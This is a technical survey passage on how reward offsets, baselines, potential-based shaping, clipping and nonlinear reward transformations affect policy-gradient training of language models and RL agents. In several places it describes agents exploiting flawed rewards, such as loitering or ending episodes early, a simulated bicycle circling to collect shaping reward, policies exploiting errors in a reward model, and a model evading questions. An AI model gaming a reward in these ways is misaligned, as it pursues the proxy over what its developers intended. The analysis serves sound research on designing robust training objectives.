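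*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recent recipes for training on checked answers, most of which subtract the mean reward of a group of outputs. RLOO and Dr. GRPO only subtract the mean, GRPO and DAPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, and MaxRL also divides by the group's mean reward. The paper shows that on freshly sampled outputs, each of these updates is a first step towards a target that weights every output in the group by $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the divisor. Subtracting the same amount from every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels, while $\tau$ has much the same role as $\beta$.

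This cancellation requires that $\tau$ not depend on the offset, which is true of the standard deviation but not of the mean. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean of 0.25 and then dividing by it gives effective rewards of 3, −1, −1 and −1. Adding 1 to every reward raises the mean to 1.25 and reduces the effective rewards to 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. An offset therefore also changes the scale of the effective rewards in a method like MaxRL, which divides by the mean.

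### An offset at every step

In tasks such as robot control, the learner may receive a reward at every step and maximise the sum over an *episode*, one attempt from start to finish. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cT$ to the total for an episode of $T$ steps, and $c\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ to the expected total. The policy influences episode length, so the gradient gains the term $c\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[T]$. The baseline identity cannot remove this term, because the total added differs between episodes.

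Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A direct policy takes 10 steps on average and succeeds 90% of the time, while a loitering policy takes 40 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. The table also includes a third policy, which gives up after one step.

| Policy | Expected steps | No offset | $c=+0.02$ | $c=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Loitering | 40 | 0.60 | 1.40 | −7.40 |
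| Giving up | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.20 |

The direct policy is the best of the three only while the offset $c$ is between −0.1 and 0.01. Above that range loitering is best, and below it giving up is best.

When a language model's steps are its tokens, adding a positive constant to each step's reward favours longer answers. Many reward models already overrate long answers, and the constant would add to that error. Subtracting a baseline from the *return*, the sum of rewards still to come, leaves the objective unchanged because the baseline enters each step's update once and does not accumulate over the episode. This holds even if the baseline depends on the text so far.

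*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to behave like an expert. A classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs $D$, an estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more for actions with a higher $D$. The agent earns zero once the episode ends. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it favours staying in the episode, while another, $\log D$, is never positive and so favours leaving it.

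Their smallest example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. The agent takes four, going back from the midpoint to the start once before reaching the goal. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps, so the best discriminator gives it $D=1/2$ and a reward of $-\ln(1/2)\approx0.69$. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, which gives $D=2/3$ and a reward of 1.10. The backward step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the detour earns 2.44, more than the 1.78 the agent would earn by copying the expert.

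Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect of the offset in an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step whatever it did. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a reward for lasting longer is enough to teach some balance. But when a simulated robot arm had to complete a task quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. Rewards that can take either sign also caused agents to fail, because early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

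Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by treating the time after an episode as an endless series of steps and learning a reward for those steps as well. An offset $c$ applied both before and after the end then adds the same total to every episode, $c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\cdots=c/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of when the episode ends, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that learning can suffer under this correction when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

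### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as deciding which incoming jobs a set of servers should accept, have no episodes. In these tasks, a per-step offset $c$ adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. It can still slow learning. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state, on the server task. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and performance differed substantially between the five versions. When they subtracted an estimate of the average reward, performance was similar in all five.

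The difference arises because the uncentred values share a large constant. In one of the paper's examples, a process cycles through three states and earns 3 on one of the three transitions, for an average of 1 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centring the rewards reduces these to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the learner no longer has to estimate the shared 100 accurately before it can detect differences of about 1. On the server task with $\gamma=0.999$, Q-learning's value estimates were around 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it.

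Naik and colleagues warn against using their method, which subtracts the average reward, on episodic tasks. If an agent earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy takes the shortest route. Subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so all policies become equally good.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers sometimes add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at a goal. If each step towards the goal also earns 3, a step forward and a step back together earn $2-1=1$. The bicycle can repeat this forever, and without discounting it eventually earns more than it would by reaching the goal. A 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm had the same fault, and their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

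Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid the problem. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every state $s$ and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

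Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it is a fixed offset for each prompt. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. For the bicycle, a move back now subtracts the 3 that the move forward added, and a round trip loses 2, as it did originally.

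From step $t$ onwards, the same sum is $-\Phi(s_t)$. In a policy gradient, shaping therefore acts like a baseline that depends only on the current state, so it doesn't change the expected update. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping in Q-learning leads to the same updates as starting the value estimates at $\Phi$. A potential close to the true value of each state makes learning easier because it leaves little for the learner to estimate.

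Potentials also explain why a constant per-step offset is harmless only in tasks that never end. Setting $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state gives $F=c$ at every step, so the offset is a form of potential-based shaping. In a task with episodes, the potential has to be zero at the end, so the shaping reward at the final step must be $c/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total of the offset from that step onwards if the task had never ended. An ordinary per-step offset adds only $c$ at that step, which leaves out most of this total.

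The condition on the final state is easy to break in language-model training. Suppose a developer scores the partial answer after every token and adds each change in the score to the reward. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one. Unless the last step resets the score to zero, training maximises the original reward plus the final score, and the policy can exploit errors in that score too.

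### Which changes preserve the best policy

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than multiplying it by a positive constant and adding potential differences may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies the changes that are permissible when the environment is known, according to what the designer wants to preserve.

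| What must stay the same | Permissible changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| The best policy with an entropy bonus of fixed strength | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average |
| The ranking of all probability distributions over episodes | Positive scaling; potential-based shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; any change to steps that can never occur |

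In the first row, a new reward $R_2$ preserves the optimal policies of $R_1$ if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$. The function $\Psi$ is then the value of each state under the new reward.

This is a weak requirement. Suppose padded, concise and wrong answers have rewards of 0.4, 1 and 0, and a transformation raises the padded answer's reward to 0.99. The concise answer is still best, but the reward gap between it and the padded answer has fallen from 0.6 to 0.01, and a training run may end long before such a small difference has much effect. With a KL penalty, the transformation also changes the optimal policy. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal probability of the concise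 answer falls from 70% to 47%.

The entropy bonus in the second row rewards randomness and is closely related to the KL penalty. That row omits scaling because scaling changes the balance between reward and bonus. Moving reward between next states doesn't matter in plain text generation, where the chosen token determines the next state, but it can matter for an agent whose tools or websites respond unpredictably. Skalse and colleagues show that such a change may be harmless in one environment and arbitrarily misleading in another with different response probabilities. They also note that practical algorithms often fail to reach the optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

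### Offsets under length normalisation

These guarantees concern the objective, and they help only if the update follows the objective's gradient. Some algorithms divide each output's update by its length $T$ so that long outputs do not dominate. The baseline identity then fails, as Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows. A prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ now contributes

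$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{c(x)}{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=c(x)\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\Big],$$

where both averages are over outputs to the prompt $x$. A positive offset therefore pushes the policy towards shorter outputs and a negative one towards longer outputs. This is the opposite of what a per-step offset does.

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, of 10 and 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5. The policy has a single parameter, and the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities with respect to it are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. Adding 1 to both rewards normally contributes $0.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.5=0$ to the expected update. If each answer's term is divided by its length, the same offset contributes $0.025-0.0025=0.0225$, which favours the short answer.

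Subtracting the average reward of several outputs to the same prompt, as GRPO does, removes the offset before the division. Methods that sample only one output per prompt cannot do this. NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE, for example, subtracts the average over a batch of different prompts. An offset common to all prompts then cancels exactly, but one that varies between prompts adds

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(c(x)-\bar c\big)\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[1/T\mid x\big]\Big]$$

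to the expected update, up to a constant factor for the batch size, where $\bar c$ is the average offset. Prompts with above-average offsets push towards shorter outputs and the rest towards longer ones. Preference data leave exactly this prompt-dependent constant undetermined in a Bradley–Terry reward model, so an accident of the reward model's training could influence how long the answers become.

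Length normalisation can also do harm when there is no offset to remove. In Schwab's example, a policy fails with probability 0.1 after 100 steps, succeeds with probability 0.1 after one step, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after 100 steps. Even with the exact average reward as the baseline, the expected update raises the probability of failure. The short success gets so much weight that the long success loses more probability than the short one gains, and the difference goes to failure. With these probabilities, failure becomes more likely only if the long outputs are more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

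Schwab also simulated training on a small artificial task built to show the effect. After 512 samples, average reward had fallen by 0.004 from its initial 0.855 with length normalisation and risen by 0.021 without it. Subtracting each prompt's exact average reward did not prevent the early fall. By 8,192 samples, however, average reward was higher with normalisation (0.971) than without it (0.955). An update that lowers reward at first can therefore still lead to a better policy later. Schwab did not test whether the full FlashREINFORCE algorithm ever loses reward in this way.

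## What an offset does with few samples, large steps or old data

The baseline identity guarantees that an offset shared by all outputs to a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. But training uses sampled updates of finite size, which an offset can change, and each update affects which outputs the policy samples next. Developers also often train on outputs from an older version of the policy, in which case an offset can change even the expected update.

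### One sampled answer, scored in different ways

The earlier policy chooses between a correct and a wrong answer using a softmax with log-odds $\theta$, and its success rate is 0.2. Developers may score the correct and wrong answers as 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or +1 and −1. The table shows the success rate after one update on a single sampled answer, with a learning rate of 1. The last row adds 1 to both scores in the first scheme.

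| Scores (correct, wrong) | Success rate after sampling the correct answer | Success rate after sampling the wrong answer | Average step in $\theta$ | Variance of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.102 |
| 0, −1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| +1, −1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.058 |
| 2, 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.518 |

If the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 0, the policy learns only from its successes, and with scores of 0 and −1 it learns only from its failures. With +1 and −1 it learns from both, and the average step doubles because the gap between the scores doubles. With scores of 2 and 1, as with the earlier offset of 10, sampling the wrong answer makes that answer more likely.

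If a success scores $1+c$ and a failure scores $c$, the variance of the step is $p(1-p)(1-p+c)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. At $p=0.2$, the variance is zero when $c=-0.8$, which is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.8. When $p$ reaches 0.8, the first two rows of the table swap variances, so no fixed scoring gives the least noise throughout training.

Step size matters too. The first two rows have the same average step, but the average success rate after the update is 0.231 in the first row and 0.227 in the second, because the success rate is a curved function of $\theta$. A smaller learning rate shrinks this difference.

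### Committal and non-committal baselines

Practitioners usually subtract a baseline to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that two baselines that give the same variance can still produce very different training runs. Such pairs exist because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so moving the same distance above or below the value that minimises it raises it equally.

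In the example with scores of 1 and 0, the minimum-variance baseline is 0.8, and baselines of −0.2 and 1.8 both give a variance of 0.16. The baseline of −0.2 gives effective rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, so whichever answer the policy samples becomes more likely, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behaviour. The baseline of 1.8 gives effective rewards of −0.8 and −1.8, so the sampled answer becomes less likely, which they call *non-committal*. Committal updates can reinforce a bad answer repeatedly, because each time the policy samples it, it becomes more likely to be sampled again.

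Most of their results are for the *natural policy gradient*, which measures steps by how much they change the output distribution. For a softmax policy, this means dividing the sampled answer's effective reward by that answer's probability. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with two answers worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The policy settled on the worse answer in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

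Reducing variance can make the final policy worse. Chung and colleagues trained a policy on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It initially chose the best action 0.6% of the time. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs converged on the second-best action. Raising this baseline by 0.5 increased the variance, yet all 15 runs reached the best action. Lowering it by 0.5 increased the variance by the same amount, but some runs again failed to reach the best action.

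The reason is that the minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, in which case sampling the second-best action makes it more likely. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, every sample makes the best action more likely, either directly or by making another action less likely. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best action with probability 1, whereas the minimum-variance baseline can fail. Choosing a baseline in this range requires knowing roughly what the two best actions are worth.

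They saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms containing goals with rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and the lowest left it unable to reach any goal. Policies trained with higher baselines got more reward but did not fully converge. With an imperfect proxy, however, more exploration can be worse, because a policy that keeps exploring is more likely to find the output with the highest proxy reward, which may be one that the proxy overrates.

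*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) makes the idea of commitment precise. Suppose the policy happens to sample the same action $a$ at every step. The *committal rate* is the largest power $\alpha$ for which the probability of all other actions, $1-\pi_t(a)$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{\alpha}$. The critical value is 1. If the other actions have probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the chance of never sampling one of them in $T$ steps is

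$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac{1}{T+1},$$

which goes to zero. If their probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the product tends to 1/2, so half of all runs never try anything else.

Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive, because the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially. Subtracting the policy's expected reward lowers the rate to 1. As the policy concentrates on one action, its expected reward approaches that action's reward, so the difference between them approaches zero and the steps stop growing. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why the baseline helps.

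With the expected reward as the baseline, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, given a suitable learning rate, but this can take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action with an expected reward of 0.95, and took about 8 million steps to shift to one with 0.97. The convergence proof assumes that the expected reward is known exactly, whereas language-model training estimates it from a few samples.

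In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems. They kept the usual weight on correct answers and scaled the weight on wrong answers up or down. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is equivalent to rescaling the reward and adding an offset. Putting less weight on wrong answers made the policy's outputs much less varied, as expected from committal behaviour.

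Putting more weight on failures preserved randomness and gave fast early gains, but the reward eventually declined, as did the chance that at least one of 100 samples was correct. Decugis and colleagues attribute the decline to parameter changes concentrated along a single direction, so high average randomness did not guarantee useful variety.

### Samples from an older policy

Generating outputs is slow, so training often reuses them for many updates or generates them with an outdated copy of the policy. Call the policy that wrote them $\mu$. Its divergence from the current policy is $D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log\mu-\log\pi_\theta]$. Only the second term depends on $\theta$, so

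$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is zero when the two policies are the same, as the baseline identity requires, but usually not otherwise. Let $\bar R_\mu$ be the old policy's average reward, and lower the baseline from $\bar R_\mu$ to $\bar R_\mu-\delta$. The expected update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(R-\bar R_\mu)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]-\delta\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

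Lowering the baseline therefore adds a pull towards the old policy, and raising it adds a push away. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty and averages over the old policy's outputs, so it penalises the new policy for making any of them very unlikely.

Suppose the samples come from an old policy that was correct 20% of the time, and the current policy is correct with probability $p$. With a baseline of 0.2, the expected step is 0.16 whatever $p$ is, so the policy keeps moving until $p$ is close to 1. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta(0.2-p)$ to the expected step. With $\delta=0.4$, the two terms cancel at $p=0.6$, and the policy stops there.

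The endless push is harmless with only two answers and an accurate checker, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it does harm. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy chose them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. Subtracting this average from each reward and multiplying by the old policy's probability gives constant pushes of −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042 on the actions' scores. The second action gets the largest upward push because the old policy chose it six times as often as the best one, and the new policy ends up choosing it every time.

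With a baseline of 0, the policy would instead converge to probabilities of 0, 0.83 and 0.17, so the best action, at 0.17, could still be sampled in the next round. Each further round multiplies its odds against the second action by $1/0.8=1.25$, so it becomes the more likely of the two in the ninth round.

### AsymRE and the safe side of the mean

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a method called AsymRE, which uses a baseline slightly below the average reward. For a policy with a separate parameter for every output, they prove that training with a baseline $V<\bar R_\mu$ converges to

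$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\{\mu(y)(R(y)-V)-\tau,\,0\}}{\bar R_\mu-V},$$

where $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy earns at least as much as the old one. Raising $V$ removes more outputs, and once $V$ reaches $\bar R_\mu$ the policy usually collapses onto a single output, which need not be the best. A very low baseline avoids this but makes learning slow.

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B on maths problems with rewards of +1 and −1. Every 250 steps, they replaced the copy of the model that generated the answers. All seven runs that used the average reward as the baseline collapsed. Training was much more stable in seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached the average from below, so the best setting was close to the point of collapse.

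*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a separate comparison on seven maths benchmarks, in which AsymRE averaged 48.4% accuracy and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE did better on four, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but worse on three competition sets, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

The effect of a low baseline depends on whether the samples are fresh or old, which explains the apparent conflict between AsymRE and the results on committal behaviour, where a lower baseline made policies lose variety. On fresh samples, the pull has no average effect, and a low baseline mainly reinforces whatever the policy happened to sample. On old samples, a low baseline also keeps the policy close to an earlier and usually more varied version of itself.

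### Tapering the failures instead

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) deal with old data differently in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They point out that negative rewards are dangerous because the training objective can improve without limit as the probability of a failed output approaches zero. With fresh samples, the policy soon stops producing that output, but training on a fixed data set keeps encountering it.

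The TOPR method trains on successes at full weight and multiplies the update for each failure by $\min\{\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y),1\}$, so a failure that is ten times less likely under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\mu$ gets a tenth of the weight. On grade-school maths problems, ordinary REINFORCE improved Llama 3 8B at first, but by the end of training most of the model's answers were degenerate. TOPR kept improving and did clearly better than training on the successes alone.

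Le Roux and colleagues also varied the baseline. With rewards of +1 and −1, a share $p$ of correct answers and a baseline $c$, the successes' share of the total weight before tapering is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)c}.$$

TOPR worked best when $\tilde p$ was about 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the training answers were correct. When 50% are correct, a baseline of $c=0.6$ gives $\tilde p=20\%$. Using the average reward as the baseline, $c=2p-1$, always gives $\tilde p=50\%$, so the best baselines for TOPR were above the average reward.

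AsymRE needs a baseline below the behaviour policy's average reward. TOPR's tapering limits the damage from failures, which makes it safer to learn more from them. A good baseline for one method may therefore be a bad choice for the other.

### Imitation, pessimism and conflicting signs

Yao and colleagues interpret AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term for imitating the old policy's answers, whose strength equals the amount by which the baseline is lowered. This term is the KL pull derived above. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) connects it to *pessimism*, the practice of assuming the worst about options that the data barely cover when learning from fixed data.

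Their analysis requires a KL penalty inside the reward. At the penalised optimum, every output has the same shaped reward, so subtracting the average leaves an effective reward of zero, regardless of which policy generated the samples. A policy at the optimum therefore stays there even when trained on old data. This generally fails without the penalty, and Arnal and colleagues tested AsymRE without it, so the analysis does not directly cover their experiments.

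Cao and colleagues then lower the baseline by $\delta$. They show that, under some technical conditions, this is equivalent to choosing the best policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Their performance guarantee without the shift needs data that cover every policy under consideration, whereas with the shift the learned policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well.

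The theorem's $\delta$ shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With 10,000 prompts and eight samples for each, it is about 0.004, far below the 0.1 in Arnal and colleagues' experiments. This kind of pessimism applies to outputs that are scarce in the data, so if a reward model overrates something the old policy often wrote, lowering the baseline does not correct the error.

The papers write the shift with different signs, which makes it easy to apply the advice backwards.

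| Work | Baseline | Setting that pulls towards the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | $c$ | $c<0$ |
| Arnal and colleagues | mean $+\,\delta V$ | $\delta V<0$ |
| Yao and colleagues | mean $-\,\beta$ | $\beta>0$ |
| Cao and colleagues | mean $-\,\delta$ | $\delta>0$ |
| Decugis and colleagues | mean $+\,\delta$ | $\delta<0$ |

Le Roux and colleagues measure $c$ from a reward of zero, while the others measure the shift from the average reward. If 10% of answers earn +1 and the rest −1, the average is −0.8, so $c=0$ is 0.8 above it. Decugis and colleagues classify AsymRE as a method that emphasises failures, which is correct when $\delta$ is positive in their notation. But Arnal and colleagues recommend a negative $\delta$, which emphasises successes.

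On old data, successes and failures may contribute unequally to the loss even when the baseline equals the average reward. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss multiplies each advantage by the answer's negative log-probability under the current policy. If failed answers have become much less likely than successful ones, they contribute more to the loss even though the advantages sum to zero.

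### Separate offsets for different strategies

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, give different subgroups of answers different baselines. For each maths problem, the model proposes several solution strategies. The researchers select four, and the model writes eight answers using each. If the whole group has an average reward of $m$ and one strategy's answers average $m_s$, the baseline for that strategy is $m+\lambda(m_s-m)$.

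A positive $\lambda$, called Alignment, compares answers more with others that use the same strategy. A negative $\lambda$, called Contrast, gives extra credit to answers from successful strategies. Suppose $m=0.5$ and $\lambda=-0.3$. A strategy with a 75% success rate has a baseline of 0.425, while one with a 25% success rate has a baseline of 0.575. Before GRPO's division, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.575 under the first strategy and 0.425 under the second.

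The strategy is part of the prompt, so each strategy's shift is an ordinary offset. On fresh samples it should cancel on average, apart from small effects because the averages and the standard deviation include the answer's own reward. Its influence should therefore come mainly from sampling noise and from taking several updates on each batch. In the later updates, Contrast pulls the policy towards its recent answers under successful strategies and pushes it away from those under unsuccessful ones.

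The table shows the average change over four competition benchmarks, in percentage points, compared with the same training at $\lambda=0$.

| Model | Method | One sample correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Alignment | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Contrast | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-Base | Alignment | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-Base | Contrast | +0.2 | +2.6 |

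When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the offsets between strategies on the Qwen model, pass@16 fell below the $\lambda=0$ result on all four benchmarks. So the match between strategy and offset matters, although the test may only show that wrong offsets do harm. The practical gain is also smaller than it looks in the table, because training with strategies at $\lambda=0$ did worse than plain GRPO. With Qwen, Contrast beat plain GRPO on pass@16 on every benchmark, but with Olmo it was only slightly better on average.

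### Clipping and random rewards

In principle, importance weighting removes the effect of an offset on old data. Multiplying each update by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$ turns the average over old samples into an average over the current policy, where the baseline identity holds. For a long answer, this ratio is the product of one ratio per token, which makes it very noisy. PPO and GRPO therefore use separate token ratios and clip them. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. An offset can change an advantage's sign and therefore which limit applies.

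Yao and colleagues tested importance ratios and clipping separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the importance ratios made almost no difference, but REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Clipping also limits how much a policy can learn from old data. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, PPO made little progress on a fixed data set because most answers soon moved outside the clipping range.

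Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping. If a coin flip decides each reward, positive and negative advantages are equally likely for every token, so the expected update is zero without clipping. Clipping can make it nonzero. When a token's probability ratio is above the upper limit, only negative advantages affect the update, and they push the token's probability back down. When the ratio is below the lower limit, only positive advantages do, and they push the probability back up.

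These corrections affect common and rare tokens differently. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with an old probability of 0.9 has limits of 0.72 and 1.08. Its probability can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can raise it but not lower it. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and can easily cross either one. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

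Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *Spurious Rewards* after finding that training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. When they removed clipping, or set up training so that clipping never took effect, the gains were no longer reliable. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, and it did so more after training. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards, which fits the idea that training amplified a habit that happened to help Qwen.

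Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation for the gains. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, the same Qwen model could complete the rest exactly for over half of the questions, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards improved performance but random ones did not. Clipping could still have brought out the memorised answers.

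Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, question whether clipping is enough to explain the improvement. They found that clipping under random rewards makes a policy more deterministic, but that this alone does not make it more accurate. They also argue that random rewards can help models that have not seen the test problems, so memorisation may not explain every case either.

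## Bending the reward scale with a nonlinear function

Shifting and scaling keep the gaps between rewards in proportion, but a nonlinear function $f$ stretches some gaps relative to others. If $f$ is increasing, replacing every reward $R$ with $f(R)$ keeps all outputs in the same order, but it can change which policy has the higher average reward.

### Why the ranking of policies changes

Training on rewards transformed by a nonlinear function $f$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[f(R)]$, which can favour a different policy than maximising $\mathbb{E}[R]$ would. Suppose a steady policy always earns 4, while an erratic one earns 0 or 9 with equal probability. The erratic policy has the higher average, 4.5. Taking the square root of every reward changes the averages to 2 for the steady policy and 1.5 for the erratic one, so the steady policy is now better. If the steady policy always earned 5, it would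 have the higher average on raw rewards, but squaring the rewards would make the erratic policy better, with an average of 40.5 against 25.

The square root is *concave*, so each additional point of reward adds less to the transformed reward than the one before. Squaring is *convex* for positive rewards, so each additional point adds more. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, interpret these shapes as economists do, with a concave utility function describing an aversion to risk and a convex one a preference for it. A policy trained on a concave transformation of the reward gains more by avoiding bad outputs than by producing excellent ones.

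Only positive scaling and adding a constant preserve the ranking of all output distributions, a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that Skalse and colleagues built on. Any other increasing $f$ therefore reverses the order of some pair of policies. Right-or-wrong rewards are an exception because they take only two values, so any increasing function just shifts and scales them.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a concave function to combine a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward. They left helpfulness scores unchanged, doubled negative harmlessness scores, and replaced each positive harmlessness score $r$ with $\log(1+r)$. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 on both. Both raw totals are 2, but the transformed totals are −1 and 1.69, so the harmful response's helpfulness no longer offsets its harm.

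Gemma 2B, a small language model, was trained with this reward and with the plain sum. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge preferred the version trained with the transformed reward in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Removing the logarithm, which flattens high scores, made little difference. Removing the doubling, which steepens the penalty for low scores, caused a severe drop in helpfulness because the model began to evade questions.

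### The highest-scoring output stays optimal

Without any constraint on the policy, the average transformed reward can never exceed the transformed reward of the best-scoring output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(R(y))\big]\le\max_y f(R(y))=f\big(\max_y R(y)\big).$$

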